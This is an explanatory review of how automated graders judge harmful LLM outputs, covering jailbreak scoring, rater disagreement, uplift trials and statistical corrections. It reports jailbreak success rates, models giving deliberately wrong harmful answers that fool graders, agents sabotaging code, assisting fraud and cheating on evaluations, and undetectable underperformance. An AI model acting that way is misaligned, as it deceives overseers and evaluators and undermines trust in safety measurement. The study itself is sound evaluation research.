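Here "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. The ratings for being specific and convincing run from 1 to 5 and are rescaled to run from 0 to 1. An answer rated 2 for being specific and 4 for being convincing gets (0.25 + 0.75)/2, or 0.5. An answer that doesn't refuse but is neither specific nor convincing gets 0, the same as a refusal. On a scale from 0 to 1, scores from phrase matching were on average 0.48 higher than people's ratings, while StrongREJECT's were only 0.01 higher.

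Souly and colleagues also found that jailbreaks tend to make models less capable, which likely explains the empty answers. To separate ability from willingness, they tried 37 attacks on Dolphin, a model trained not to refuse. Dolphin would answer harmful requests without a jailbreak, so any drop in quality had to come from the attack. They also tried the attacks on GPT-4o, using 171 harmless exam questions. In both tests, the attacks that best overcame other models' refusals tended to produce worse answers.

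This doesn't mean the models were safe. Only two attacks scored above 0.5 on GPT-4o, but someone who tried every attack and kept the best answer to each request would have scored at least 0.95 on all three models tested. The true figure is probably somewhat lower, because picking the highest-scoring of so many answers tends to pick ones the grader scored too high by mistake.

### Convincing but wrong

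StrongREJECT's formula has no term for accuracy, so an answer with precise quantities and a confident tone can get full marks even if the procedure it describes would fail. *"Not Aligned" is Not "Malicious"* (2024) found that many apparent jailbreaks were hallucinations, and proposed separate checks for whether an answer is factually accurate and whether it would work.

Yan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Confusion is the Final Barrier*, tested whether graders' verdicts change when dangerous knowledge is removed from an answer. They wrote 50 questions and answers based on real criminal knowledge about drugs, weapons and fraud. They replaced a quarter, half, three quarters or all of the real content with fabricated claims, but kept the malicious tone. Four language models graded the results, using five prompts from earlier jailbreak studies. The table shows the percentage of answers that each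 model still flagged after all the real content was replaced.

| Grading prompt | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3 | Qwen2.5 32B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95 | 83 | 92 | 65 |
| 2 | 91 | 45 | 94 | 47 |
| 3 | 90 | 82 | 95 | 100 |
| 4 | 60 | 36 | 0 | 40 |
| 5 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 98 |

The prompt mattered at least as much as the model. Qwen2.5 32B flagged none of the fabricated answers with the fourth prompt and all of them with the fifth. But flagging few answers isn't necessarily good, since a grader that called everything safe would flag none. The prompts led to inconsistent verdicts even on answers that kept all their real content.

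Yan and colleagues call these flags false positives, which is fair only if the grader is supposed to detect information that someone could use to cause harm. If it is supposed to detect a chatbot's attempts to help with a crime, it should flag a confident fake recipe.

The graders may also have lacked the knowledge to tell real instructions from fake ones. Yan and colleagues gave the same four models more than 11,000 true-or-false statements about the three subjects, and the models got only about 62% to 67% right. A chatbot with such gaps will often invent details, and a grader with the same gaps won't recognise them as invented. Newer models know more, which should make them better graders but also more dangerous as chatbots. Gemini 2.5 Flash reliably answered 66% to 70% of the multiple-choice questions in each subject, compared with about 55% for GPT-4o.

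Models can also give useless answers instead of refusing or telling the truth. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (Panfilov, Kortukov et al., 2026) found that some leading models respond to harmful requests with text that sounds harmful but is subtly wrong. These answers fooled every grader tested that relied on the output alone. More capable models produced more convincing fakes, and the tendency to produce them varied unpredictably, even among models of the same family.

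Panfilov and colleagues could detect the fakes with probes, simple classifiers that take a model's internal numerical state as input instead of its text. Probes are useful to a developer, but an outside tester who can only send prompts can't use them. Panfilov and colleagues acknowledge that the fake answers may frustrate attackers, but they still consider the behaviour worrying because it shows how hard it is to control what a model does when helpfulness and harmlessness conflict.

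Fake answers can also be a deliberate defence. In *Training with Honeypots*, Pandey, Jin and colleagues (2026) train models to prefer nonsense to working instructions if their safeguards fail. In one example, a guide to writing hate mail tells the user to find invisible stamps that exist only on Tuesdays. StrongREJECT, the HarmBench classifier, JailJudge and WildGuard all rated this answer harmful, but a person did not. The team has released 5,000 similar answers that most current graders wrongly flag.

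Human annotators found the trained models' answers less actionable and often nonsensical. A developer who relied on one of those four graders would miss much of the benefit of this defence. *HoneyTrap* (2026), which tests another way of misleading attackers, handles this by giving misleading answers their own level on a five-point scale of harm.

### When to grade compliance and when to grade usable harm

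Compliance is the better thing to measure when testing a model's refusals, because a chatbot that willingly gives a faulty recipe today may give a correct one after its next upgrade. It is also the right measure when the text itself is harmful, as with threats or hate speech, because the harm doesn't depend on whether any instructions work.

Usable harm matters more than compliance for estimating what an attacker could achieve, and the choice of measure can change which attack looks worse. Suppose attack A gets a chatbot to comply with 60 of 100 harmful requests, but only 6 of the answers would work. Attack B gets it to comply with 30, and 20 of those answers would work. A compliance grader rates A as worse, although B produces more than three times as many usable answers. Such reversals are plausible because some attacks overcome refusals but make the answers worse.

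In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, labellers could mark malicious code as harmful even if it wouldn't run. People judged 22% of outputs harmful, so the share that would have helped an attacker was presumably lower.

Whether an answer would actually help someone cause harm is much harder to grade than whether the model complied. Someone has to know or find out whether the instructions work, and even a recipe with one mistake may be enough for an expert who can correct it. For subjects such as biological weapons, a developer could use a compliance grader to find suspicious answers and have specialists examine them. The developer would then have a compliance rate, which measures how often the model failed to refuse, and the specialists' assessment of how dangerous the answers were.

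### Unfamiliar terms and changed policies

Whether a text is unsafe can depend on facts outside it and on rules that differ between products. For example, a request may contain slang the grader has never encountered, and a news organisation may need accurate descriptions of violence that a children's app would forbid.

*Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 graders, three of them designed specifically for safety, on both problems. Most of the texts they graded were users' requests rather than chatbots' answers, though the results for answers were similar.

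The test of unfamiliar facts used 194 English requests that involved slang or events from after July 2024, around when the graders' training data ended. Adding a short explanation of the unfamiliar term raised the average F1 score by 0.06, with effects ranging from a gain of 0.09 for gpt-oss to a slight loss for Qwen3. Irrelevant explanations did little harm. In a second set of 779 requests and answers in French, Arabic, Korean and Japanese, explaining local terms brought no consistent benefit, probably because the graders could already interpret most of them.

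Graders were worse at following new rules. Alloula and colleagues wrote two variants of their standard policy. One classified any mention of self-harm as safe and any mention of sexual content as unsafe. The other classified any mention of a sensitive topic as unsafe, including a request for self-harm support. On the multilingual set, more than 15% of verdicts should have changed under these policies, but the graders changed only about 5%.

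Removing the entire policy from the instructions had almost no effect on accuracy, measured against the standard policy. So even good agreement with people doesn't show that a grader applied the developer's policy. It may have applied what it learned in training and happened to reach the same verdicts.

Two further tests make it unlikely that the graders failed to understand the new policies. The first test used an absurd policy that declared only ball sports unsafe, and most graders applied it perfectly. The exceptions were the Claude models and Cohere's Tiny Aya, which misjudged 15% to 45% of the requests that were truly harmful but had nothing to do with sport.

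In the second test, Alloula and colleagues kept the definitions but removed every mention of safety, and asked the graders to answer "category 1" or "category 2" instead of "safe" or "unsafe". The graders then changed more than twice as many of their verdicts under the two variant policies. This suggests that they could follow the definitions but their safety training often overrode them.

Some of this resistance is desirable. Few developers would want a grader that approves all self-harm content because of one line in its instructions, and a grader that accepts any new rule is also easier to manipulate. But a developer with an unusual policy needs to know which rules the grader will follow. Llama Guard did poorly on the ball-sports policy, even though Meta had trained the original version to call a conversation safe when the policy omits the category it violates.

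### Bad advice and missing warnings

Some harmful answers contain nothing that looks dangerous. A chatbot may confidently estimate someone's credit score or recommend rejecting a job applicant, without mentioning that it lacks the information to do so.

*LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) compares graders on this kind of answer and on more obvious harms. GPT-4o mini answered 300 requests for advice in regulated fields or for automated decisions, and 56 requests about violence, self-harm, crime and similar topics. The researchers translated every request and answer from English into French, Arabic, Farsi, Telugu and Hindi. Six graders then gave yes-or-no verdicts on six criteria: refusal, safety, helpfulness, explanation, warnings and cultural sensitivity.

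Translating an answer shouldn't change whether it is safe, so a consistent grader would give the same verdict in all six languages. The table gives the raw agreement between languages, followed by Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement much as kappa does.

| Grader and criterion | Advice and decisions | Violence and similar topics |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, safety | 87.3%, alpha 0.46 | 94.7%, alpha 0.80 |
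| GPT-4o mini, safety | 100%, alpha undefined | 84.6%, alpha 0.50 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, safety | 80.0%, alpha 0.58 | 93.8%, alpha 0.76 |
| Command A, safety | 98.7%, alpha 0.09 | 94.6%, alpha 0.37 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, safety | 98.1%, alpha 0.51 | 97.4%, alpha 0.79 |
| Gemma 3 27B, safety | 98.8%, alpha 0.29 | 95.5%, alpha 0.75 |
| Command A, refusal | 99.9%, alpha 0.00 | 96.0%, alpha 0.91 |

Command A's row for refusals shows how agreement can be almost perfect while alpha is zero. The model gave 1,800 verdicts on advice, one for each of the 300 answers in each of six languages. Returning "refusal" once and "not a refusal" 1,799 times would produce exactly these two figures, so they are no evidence that the model can recognise a refusal.

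Its safety verdicts on advice had a similar problem. The figures imply that it called about 13 of the 1,800 answers unsafe. When it called an answer unsafe in one language, it gave the same verdict in another language only about one time in ten. GPT-4o mini, which had written the answers, called all of them safe in every language.

The graders also disagreed with one another. On the safety of the English advice, their raw agreement was 73.8%, but their alpha was −0.04, slightly worse than chance. Claude Haiku 4.5 probably accounts for most of the disagreement. It rated most of the advice unsafe on the grounds that a language model shouldn't give such advice in regulated fields. That policy is defensible, but the graders were asked only whether each response was safe, and their instructions didn't specify whether to apply it.

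The graders agreed much better on violence and similar topics, where their alpha for safety in English was 0.60. This isn't strong evidence that they can detect violent content, because GPT-4o mini had mostly refused those requests or given standard disclaimers, so the graders were largely agreeing about refusals. The study also had no human labels to check the verdicts against.

Vishnubhotla and colleagues read some of Gemini 2.5 Flash's verdicts in English and Hindi and found that it often failed to flag missing warnings, even though its instructions covered them. In one case it rated a Hindi answer unsafe for lacking a warning but passed the English original, which lacked the same warning. They concluded that Gemini was better at recognising appropriate content than at detecting omissions. This weakness matters for medical or financial advice, where the harm may come from an unmentioned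 risk.

### Long conversations and the actions of agents

A grader that checks one message at a time can miss harm that builds up over a conversation. Someone planning invoice fraud might ask how a supplier formats its invoices, who usually approves payments at a large company, and how to word a polite reminder. Each answer could be harmless by itself. In *LH-DECEPTION*, Xu et al. (2026) simulated long interactions with language models and found "chains of deception" that single-turn tests can't reveal.

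Grading the whole conversation can help catch gradual jailbreaks. *HoneyRoute* (2026) describes a rule that tracks how a user's requests escalate over a session. It caught every gradual jailbreak in the test and flagged at most 7% of harmless sessions. If one session in 1,000 is an attack, that could mean about 70 false alarms for each real attack, so the rule would work better for choosing which sessions to review than for blocking users.

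Agents carry out tasks by running programs and changing files, so the harm they do may not appear in any message to the user. An agent could delete a failing test and truthfully report that all remaining tests pass. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments in which leading models sabotaged code and assisted fraud while working as agents. The UK's AI Security Institute reports in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that it found cheating in all of its capability evaluations. A model that exploits a flaw in a task can appear to have completed it, so a grader that checks only the result would record a success.

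To judge an agent, a grader needs a record of the agent's actions and of what the user had authorised, because the same command may be routine in one project and sabotage in another. These records can be very long, with one harmful step among thousands of ordinary ones. The ordinary steps resemble the harmless padding that made WildGuard classify every harmful output as safe in Eiras and colleagues' test.

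A grader may miss poor work even with a complete record, because it also has to know how well the agent could have done. An agent that held back on purpose could leave much the same record as one that did its best and fell short.

### Whether a better rubric fills the gaps

Developers can reply that the instructions are at fault and that a more complete rubric would fix them. StrongREJECT is good evidence for this. Souly and colleagues asked whether an answer was specific and convincing, which removed nearly all of the exaggeration caused by phrase matching. A developer could add questions about whether the steps would work, whether a warning is missing and whether the agent exceeded its permissions.

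But adding a question doesn't ensure that the grader can answer it. Gemini failed to notice missing warnings even when asked about them. In Alloula and colleagues' study, graders often kept their old verdicts when the policy changed, and they made better use of new facts than of new rules. The graders' better use of facts suggests that a developer who wants to measure whether a harmful answer is usable should give the grader an expert's list of the essential steps and have it compare the answer with the list. For the most dangerous subjects, such a list would itself be hazardous, so only a few organisations could safely run the grader.

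Targeted edits like those Chen and colleagues made to scientific claims can also test each question in a rubric. Yan and colleagues' altered answers test whether graders detect usable harm. When they replaced between a quarter and three quarters of the real content, the graders flagged only slightly fewer answers, so the graders' prompts measured usable content poorly. For warnings, a researcher could delete the sentence about risk from good financial advice and check whether the verdict on warnings changes. For agents, the researcher could keep the actions the same and change what the user had authorised.

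The test works only for omissions that someone has already thought of. To find others, a developer could ask specialists who haven't seen the rubric to read a sample of the outputs that the grader passed and describe any harm they see. A financial adviser might notice that an answer ignores a tax penalty, and a nurse might notice that one omits a drug interaction.

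## Are human raters a sound standard?

When researchers measure a grader's agreement with human raters, they count every disagreement as the grader's mistake, even if the rater was tired, misread the policy or held an unusual view of what is harmful. Whether that is fair depends on how good the human labels are.

### Errors in essay scoring

*Contrasting Automated and Human Scoring of Essays* (Zhang, 2013), an ETS overview, lists common errors that human raters make. Some raters are consistently harsh or lenient, and some avoid the top and bottom of the scale. Raters may also overrate an essay's argument because they like its style, or mark down an average essay because the one before it was excellent. Their standards can drift over time. Zhang adds that researchers know little about how raters reach their scores, particularly under real working conditions. A program trained on those scores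 can therefore pick up faults that nobody has identified.

Testing organisations train, certify and monitor their raters. On important tests, two people usually score each essay, and a third settles any large difference. This helps when the raters' errors differ, but if both give too much credit for length, their scores match and nobody checks the essay again.

### Comparing scores with other signs of writing skill

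One way to test human scores is to compare them with evidence from outside the exam. Powers, Burstein and colleagues (2000) did this in *Comparing the Validity of Automated and Human Essay Scoring*, with about 900 prospective graduate students who had each written two GRE essays. The students also supplied their grades, reports of their success with writing, and two pieces of coursework. The table gives each indicator's correlation with the essay scores.

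| Indicator | One reader | Two readers | E-rater | One reader and e-rater |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coursework, graded by trained essay readers | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.24 | 0.33 |
| Grades in courses with much writing | 0.29 | 0.34 | 0.27 | 0.33 |
| Self-comparison with peers | 0.24 | 0.29 | 0.17 | 0.25 |
| Success with kinds of writing | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.16 | 0.23 |
| Overall grades | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.20 |
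| Success with planning, drafting and revising | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.18 |
| Grades in main subject | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.15 |
| Coursework, graded by professors | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.15 |
| Accomplishments, such as publications | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.08 |

People mostly did better than e-rater. Two readers beat it on eight of the nine indicators and a single reader beat it on seven, though many of the gaps were small. Powers and colleagues used an early version of e-rater and had only about half the usual number of essays per question to train it. Adding e-rater's score to one reader's score raised its correlation with all nine indicators, so e-rater added some information that the reader's score lacked.

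The two coursework rows suggest that part of the human advantage may have come from trained readers rewarding the same things in coursework as in exam essays. A single reader's scores had a correlation with coursework grades 0.07 higher than e-rater's when trained essay readers had graded the coursework, but only 0.01 higher when professors had graded it. However, professors in different courses have different standards, which would weaken both the reader's and e-rater's correlations with their grades and could hide a real difference.

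The human scores were only a modest guide to how well students wrote elsewhere, partly because the indicators of that writing were inconsistent. The trained readers' grades for a student's two pieces of coursework correlated at only 0.40. Correcting for that inconsistency raises the two readers' best correlation from 0.38 to about 0.50, which is still far from perfect. Powers and colleagues therefore declined to treat human scores as a "gold standard". They warned that strong agreement between people and a program might partly reflect "the sharing of largely irrelevant variation", such as a common preference for long essays.

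### How much people disagree about harm

The GRE readers used the same detailed scoring guide. Two readers gave an essay the same score 68% of the time and scored it within a point of each other 99% of the time. People who label harmful text often agree much less.

An early large study showed how much the choice of rater matters. For *DICES Dataset* (2023), Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues had 123 people in the US judge 350 conversations in which someone had tried to provoke a chatbot. After they removed 19 careless raters, they had 104 judgments of each conversation, while most studies collect three to five. Trust and safety experts at Google also labeled the conversations. The experts disagreed with the crowd's majority on 34% of the conversations, including 30% that the experts called unsafe and the crowd called safe. An automated grader that reproduced the experts' labels perfectly would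 therefore have agreed with the crowd's majority only 66% of the time.

In newer studies, agreement depends heavily on the material. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of hate speech on German-language TikTok, pairs of raters agreed on over 90% of comments about clear-cut topics but only 56% to 69% of those about contested ones. In *BabelSafe* (2026), individual raters' verdicts matched the labels in a multilingual test set on 88.1% of simple requests but only 72.6% of responses written to fall close to the policy's limits. In *DisaBench* (2026), which covers harms to disabled people, raters' average kappa on whether a response was harmful was just 0.31.

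Raters' backgrounds explain some of their disagreement. *Whose View of Safety?* (2025) asked people how harmful they found AI-generated images, on a scale from 0 to 4. Black raters averaged 1.2 and white raters 0.77, while women averaged 1.08 and men 0.85. Age made almost no difference. People aren't always stricter than outsiders about content that targets their own group. In *ModelCitizens* (2025), group members rated content about Asian people as more toxic than outsiders did, but rated content about Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women as less toxic.

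But a rater's background is a poor predictor of their verdict. In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had 100 people rate the harmfulness of the same 150 requests, most of them deliberately borderline. Raters' demographic and psychological traits explained about 2% of the variation in ratings, or 7% when the analysis allowed for combinations of traits. Features of the requests, such as whether they involved harm to children, explained 27%. A more diverse panel will therefore capture some real differences, but people with similar backgrounds will still often disagree.

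### What a majority vote of three hides

Many test sets record only the majority vote of three raters. Suppose 60% of people would call a certain output unsafe and 40% would call it safe. The chance that most of a random panel of three would call it unsafe is

0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.648.

If 60% of raters would call an output unsafe and 40% would call it safe, about 35% of randomly chosen three-person panels would label it safe by majority vote. A unanimous vote doesn't rule out this division among raters, since 28% of panels would be unanimous one way or the other (0.6³ + 0.4³).

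These accidents limit how closely any grader can match the labels. For example, a test set might have 1,000 outputs, each labelled by a different panel of three people. Everyone agrees about 700 of the outputs, and people split 60–40 on the other 300. The table shows how often, on average, each of four graders would match the labels if all four judged the 700 easy outputs correctly.

| Verdict on the 300 divided outputs | Match with labels, all 1,000 outputs |
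|---|---|
| Always the view of most people | 89% |
| The view of one more person, picked at random | 86% |
| A coin toss | 85% |
| Always the view of the minority | 81% |

No grader could score above 89% on this set on average, because the remaining mismatches depend on who happened to be on each panel. The best and worst graders in the table give opposite verdicts on every divided output, yet their scores differ by only 9 points. With 25 raters per output instead of three, the maximum average score would rise to about 95%.

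Mistakes that most raters share don't lower the ceiling, but they can be more misleading. If all three raters miss a dangerous step because it is written in technical language, a grader appears right if it also misses the step and wrong if it catches it.

### Whether specialists agree

Specialists are less likely to miss a dangerous step, but they don't always agree. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 chatbot replies about mental health on eight qualities, after a 90-minute session to align their standards. The intraclass correlation, roughly the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between replies, was between 0.09 and 0.30. The psychiatrists disagreed more about replies on suicide than about replies on attention deficit disorder, but only by 0.14 points on a five-point scale.

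The lowest figure was for how well a reply explained the chatbot's limits. One psychiatrist wanted an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI, and so gave 92% of the replies a 2 out of 5. Another was satisfied if a reply suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy. Jafari and colleagues call this conflict irreducible, which is partly right. If a clearer rubric required the reminder, the psychiatrists would probably agree on which replies contained one, but they could still disagree about whether a good reply needs it.

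Experts agree much more on narrower questions. *SciHazard* (Li, Xiong et al., 2026) asked three doctoral candidates to judge answers to hazardous scientific questions, which took about an hour and a half per answer. Their agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.57 for a single rating of overall harm, 0.81 for whether someone could carry out the instructions, and 0.77 for whether the answer added dangerous knowledge that was hard to find elsewhere. *FUSE* (Jin, Zhang et al., 2026) reports an intraclass correlation of 0.85 among three experts who rated how usable harmful answers on chemical and biological topics were.

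Experts can also be more consistent than crowd workers. In *Understanding and Analyzing Inappropriately Targeting Language in Online Discourse* (2025), experts judging whether a comment targeted someone inappropriately had a kappa of 0.58, compared with 0.36 for crowd workers.

### Two conclusions from the same disagreement

People who trust graders can argue that if careful people disagree, it is unreasonable to expect a program to match them perfectly. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) supports this argument. Across several text-labelling tasks, language models agreed with people about as often as people agreed with one another, and both kinds of agreement were less frequent on the harder tasks. Crowd workers agreed with the other human raters less often than the models did.

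Sceptics can reply that matching human raters is easy and proves little when those raters barely agree with each other. *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026), a study of research questions in astronomy, had a non-expert and a professional team label the same 90 items. Every model agreed with the professionals at least slightly more than the non-expert did. Two leading models from different companies had a kappa of 0.60 with each other, three times the kappa between the non-expert and the professionals. A researcher who had checked one model only against the other would have thought the labels were fairly reliable.

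The first argument can justify replacing a rater with a program, but it can't show that either measures harm accurately. Agreement with human raters is a more demanding test when the raters agree closely with each other, as Jin and colleagues' experts did. Their automated grader ranked the answers roughly as the experts did (rank correlation 0.63) but scored them 18 points higher on a 100-point scale. Jin and colleagues therefore use it to rank models, not to estimate absolute risk. If the experts had disagreed widely, an 18-point error would have been much harder to detect.

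Loose descriptions of agreement add to the confusion. *MHSafeEval* (2026) reports that a language model matched mental-health experts' verdicts on 78% to 87% of items and calls this strong alignment. The kappas, which correct for chance agreement, were only 0.33 to 0.39, or "fair" on the scale the paper uses.

### Averages, distributions and experts

Averaging ratings works well when raters share a standard but sometimes apply it carelessly. In the TikTok study, an independent expert had an average kappa of 0.65 with individual crowd workers, who had only 0.47 with one another. This suggests that many of the workers' disagreements were random slips in applying a shared standard. The expert also agreed with the crowd's majority on 88.3% of comments, and on 96.3% of those where the crowd was unanimous.

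When raters differ on principle, their average score may represent nobody's opinion. One psychiatrist might give a reply 4 because it suggests professional help, while another gives it 2 because it lacks a reminder, for an average of 3. A developer could instead keep every rating and train a grader to predict what share of people would call an output unsafe. The developer would still have to choose a cut-off for blocking outputs. They might block suicide advice if at least 20% of people would consider it unsafe, but a crude joke only if at least 60% would. This makes the developer's value judgment explicit, whereas a majority vote sets the cut-off at 50% for everything.

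Deferring to experts makes most sense for factual questions, such as whether a chemical procedure would work. It is harder to justify for offensive language, because much of the harm lies in how people react, and specialists have no special authority on that.

### Testing what people can do with the answers

Researchers can test what happens when people use a model's answers, rather than rely on opinions about them. For malicious code, they can run the program on an isolated computer. For other instructions, they can measure "uplift", which *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) describes as the change in what people can do when they have access to AI.

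The largest public trial of this kind in a biology laboratory is *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). Over eight weeks, 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted tasks that model how to make a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use only the internet, and half could also use leading language models with their safety classifiers turned off. The core tasks were completed by 5.2% of the group with language models and 6.6% of the internet-only group.

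The models may still have helped. The group with language models was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. A later analysis estimated that the models made people about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

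*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026) examined the participants' conversations and found that the models often gave incorrect advice, such as recommending the wrong DNA fragments. A grader that rewards specific and convincing answers could have rated this advice highly dangerous. Newer models gave correct advice where the older ones had failed, so the trial's result may already be out of date.

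Outcome tests also rely on stand-ins. Hong and colleagues' participants were mostly undergraduates, worked with a relatively harmless virus and didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) points out that researchers can't recruit terrorists, so they have to guess which characteristics of terrorists matter. Testing novices on a computer is cheaper, as *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) did with 57 people, but it doesn't measure manual skill.

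Researchers disagree about what such trials should aim for. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues that they should describe in detail how AI changes people's behaviour, and that seeking statistical power makes no sense. Detailed description can explain why someone failed, but a developer deciding whether to release a model also needs to know roughly how much the model helps people.

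A trial can raise serious ethical problems, because it may teach people dangerous skills and its published results may show attackers which steps are hardest. An ethics board approved Hong and colleagues' trial, all participants had safety training, and outside advisers considered the risks of publishing before authorising it. For some harms, no precautions would make a trial ethical. For example, researchers could not ethically give harmful advice to people at risk of suicide to measure how many were injured.

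A trial could provide a better standard for checking a grader, though it can't replace one, because it tests a model's help as a whole and a grader has to judge thousands of separate outputs. Hong and colleagues kept the conversations of 77 participants who used language models and recorded how far each one got. Researchers could test whether the replies a grader rates most dangerous went to the people who made the most progress.

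## Can a grader's errors be measured and corrected?

Some people would trust a grader for a stated use even if it makes some errors, as long as they know how common each kind of error is and can allow for it. Sceptics doubt that this is possible, because error rates measured on one set of outputs may not hold for another.

### Correcting the flagged rate

Suppose a share p of a chatbot's outputs is unsafe. A grader flags some of these correctly and some of the safe outputs by mistake, so

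flagged rate = TPR × p + FPR × (1 − p).

TPR, the true positive rate, is another name for recall, and FPR is the false positive rate. Solving for p gives

p = (flagged rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this formula in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. The formula can be reused when the share of unsafe outputs changes, unlike the method of multiplying the flagged rate by the grader's precision.

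If a grader with a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 5% flags 6.7% of outputs, the formula estimates that (6.7% − 5%) / (90% − 5%), or 2%, of the outputs are unsafe. But if the false positive rate is really 6%, the estimate should be 0.8%, and at 7% the formula gives a negative number. Small errors in the false positive rate matter this much because most of the grader's flags are false alarms. An error in the true positive rate matters much less, since lowering it from 90% to 80% only raises the estimate from 2% to 2.3%.

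People would have to label about 7,300 safe outputs to measure a false positive rate of 5% to within half a percentage point. Even then, the corrected estimate of the share of outputs that are unsafe could be anywhere from 1.4% to 2.6%. With very few labels, the correction is useless. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) applied the correction to a grader that checked whether recommended titles were in a catalogue. For one catalogue, it estimated one of the grader's error rates from only three labelled examples, and three of the four corrected results fell below zero.

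*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) added confidence intervals that allow for uncertainty in the grader's error rates. In simulations with 1,000 graded answers and 200 human labels, these 95% intervals contained the true rate about 95% of the time. The usual interval around the raw rate almost never did, because it allows for random variation but not for the grader's mistakes. Grading more outputs narrows that interval without making it more accurate.

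### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference is another way to combine a few human labels with many automated verdicts. People label a random sample of the outputs, and the developer compares the grader's unsafe rate on that sample with theirs. If the grader flags 7.1% of the sample and people call 2.2% of it unsafe, the grader overcounts by 4.9 percentage points. The developer subtracts this from the grader's rate on all the outputs, say 6.7%, and estimates that 1.8% of them are unsafe.

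A refined version, PPI++, gives the grader a weight, λ:

estimate = people's rate on the sample + λ × (grader's rate on all outputs − grader's rate on the sample).

PPI++ gives the grader's judgments whatever weight makes the estimate least noisy, so a poor grader has little influence. A weight of 1 gives the original method, and a weight of 0 leaves the grader out.

The table compares these methods for the same grader when 2% of outputs are unsafe and people can label 5,000 outputs. The 95% margins are approximate and assume a practically unlimited number of automated verdicts.

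| How the developer uses 5,000 human labels | Margin of error, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Label random outputs and ignore the grader | ±0.39 |
| Measure both error rates, then apply the correction formula | ±0.72 |
| Original prediction-powered inference | ±0.61 |
| PPI++ | ±0.34 |
| Label 2,000 flagged outputs and 3,000 passed ones | ±0.20 |

Two of the methods do worse than using human labels alone. Lee and colleagues worked out when the correction formula beats using the same number of human labels without the grader. Under their condition, a grader with 5% error rates in both directions helps only if the true rate is between about 6% and 94%. None of the seven graders they tested on human votes between chatbots met the condition, though GPT-4.1-mini did on an easier benchmark.

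Here, PPI++ improves on human labels alone by only about as much as 29% more labels would. If half the outputs were unsafe, the same grader would help as much as having 3.6 times as many labels. Automated verdicts therefore help least when harm is rare, which is also when human labelling is most expensive.

The last method uses the grader to choose what people read. The flagged outputs make up 6.7% of the total but contain 90% of the unsafe ones, so it is worth reading many of them. To estimate the total number of unsafe outputs, the developer multiplies each group's unsafe share by the group's size and adds the results. About six of the 3,000 passed outputs would be unsafe, which is just enough for a rough estimate of what the grader misses.

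### Error rates that don't transfer

Labelling thousands of outputs from every new model is expensive, so a developer may want to reuse old labels. Prediction-powered inference requires labels from a random sample of the outputs under test, which rules this out. The correction formula can use old labels, and Lee and colleagues showed that it stays accurate when the share of unsafe outputs changes, if the grader's two error rates stay the same. But audits of safety graders have found that these rates vary with the model and the attack.

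*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that reuse can fail badly. Mistral Large graded answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to biology questions. An answer key gave each model's true accuracy.

| Method | Gemma's estimated lead, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Answer key | +4.8 | |
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Formula, same error rates for both models | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
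| Formula, separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, separate labels | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The raw verdicts put the wrong model ahead, and the formula with shared error rates made the mistake much worse. With separate error rates, the formula gave an interval too wide to be useful. PPI++ put the right model ahead but overstated its lead. The formula divides by TPR − FPR, which is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that does no better than chance. This difference was only 0.09 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's, so small mistakes in the estimated error rates caused large mistakes in the result.

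Fiedler recommends measuring this difference separately for each model and making weaker claims when it is small or varies between models. A typical safety grader may do better than Mistral Large did on Gemma's answers. But even in mathematics, where the same grader did much better, the formula with shared error rates gave Qwen a clear lead although the two models were practically tied.

A grader's error rates can differ between attacks, which can bias comparisons of their success rates. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) points out that attacks using strings of nonsense may confuse a model into giving hallucinated replies, which graders often mistake for successes. Using the same grader for every attack therefore doesn't make the success rates comparable, and neither would correcting them all with the same error rates.

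### Very rare harms

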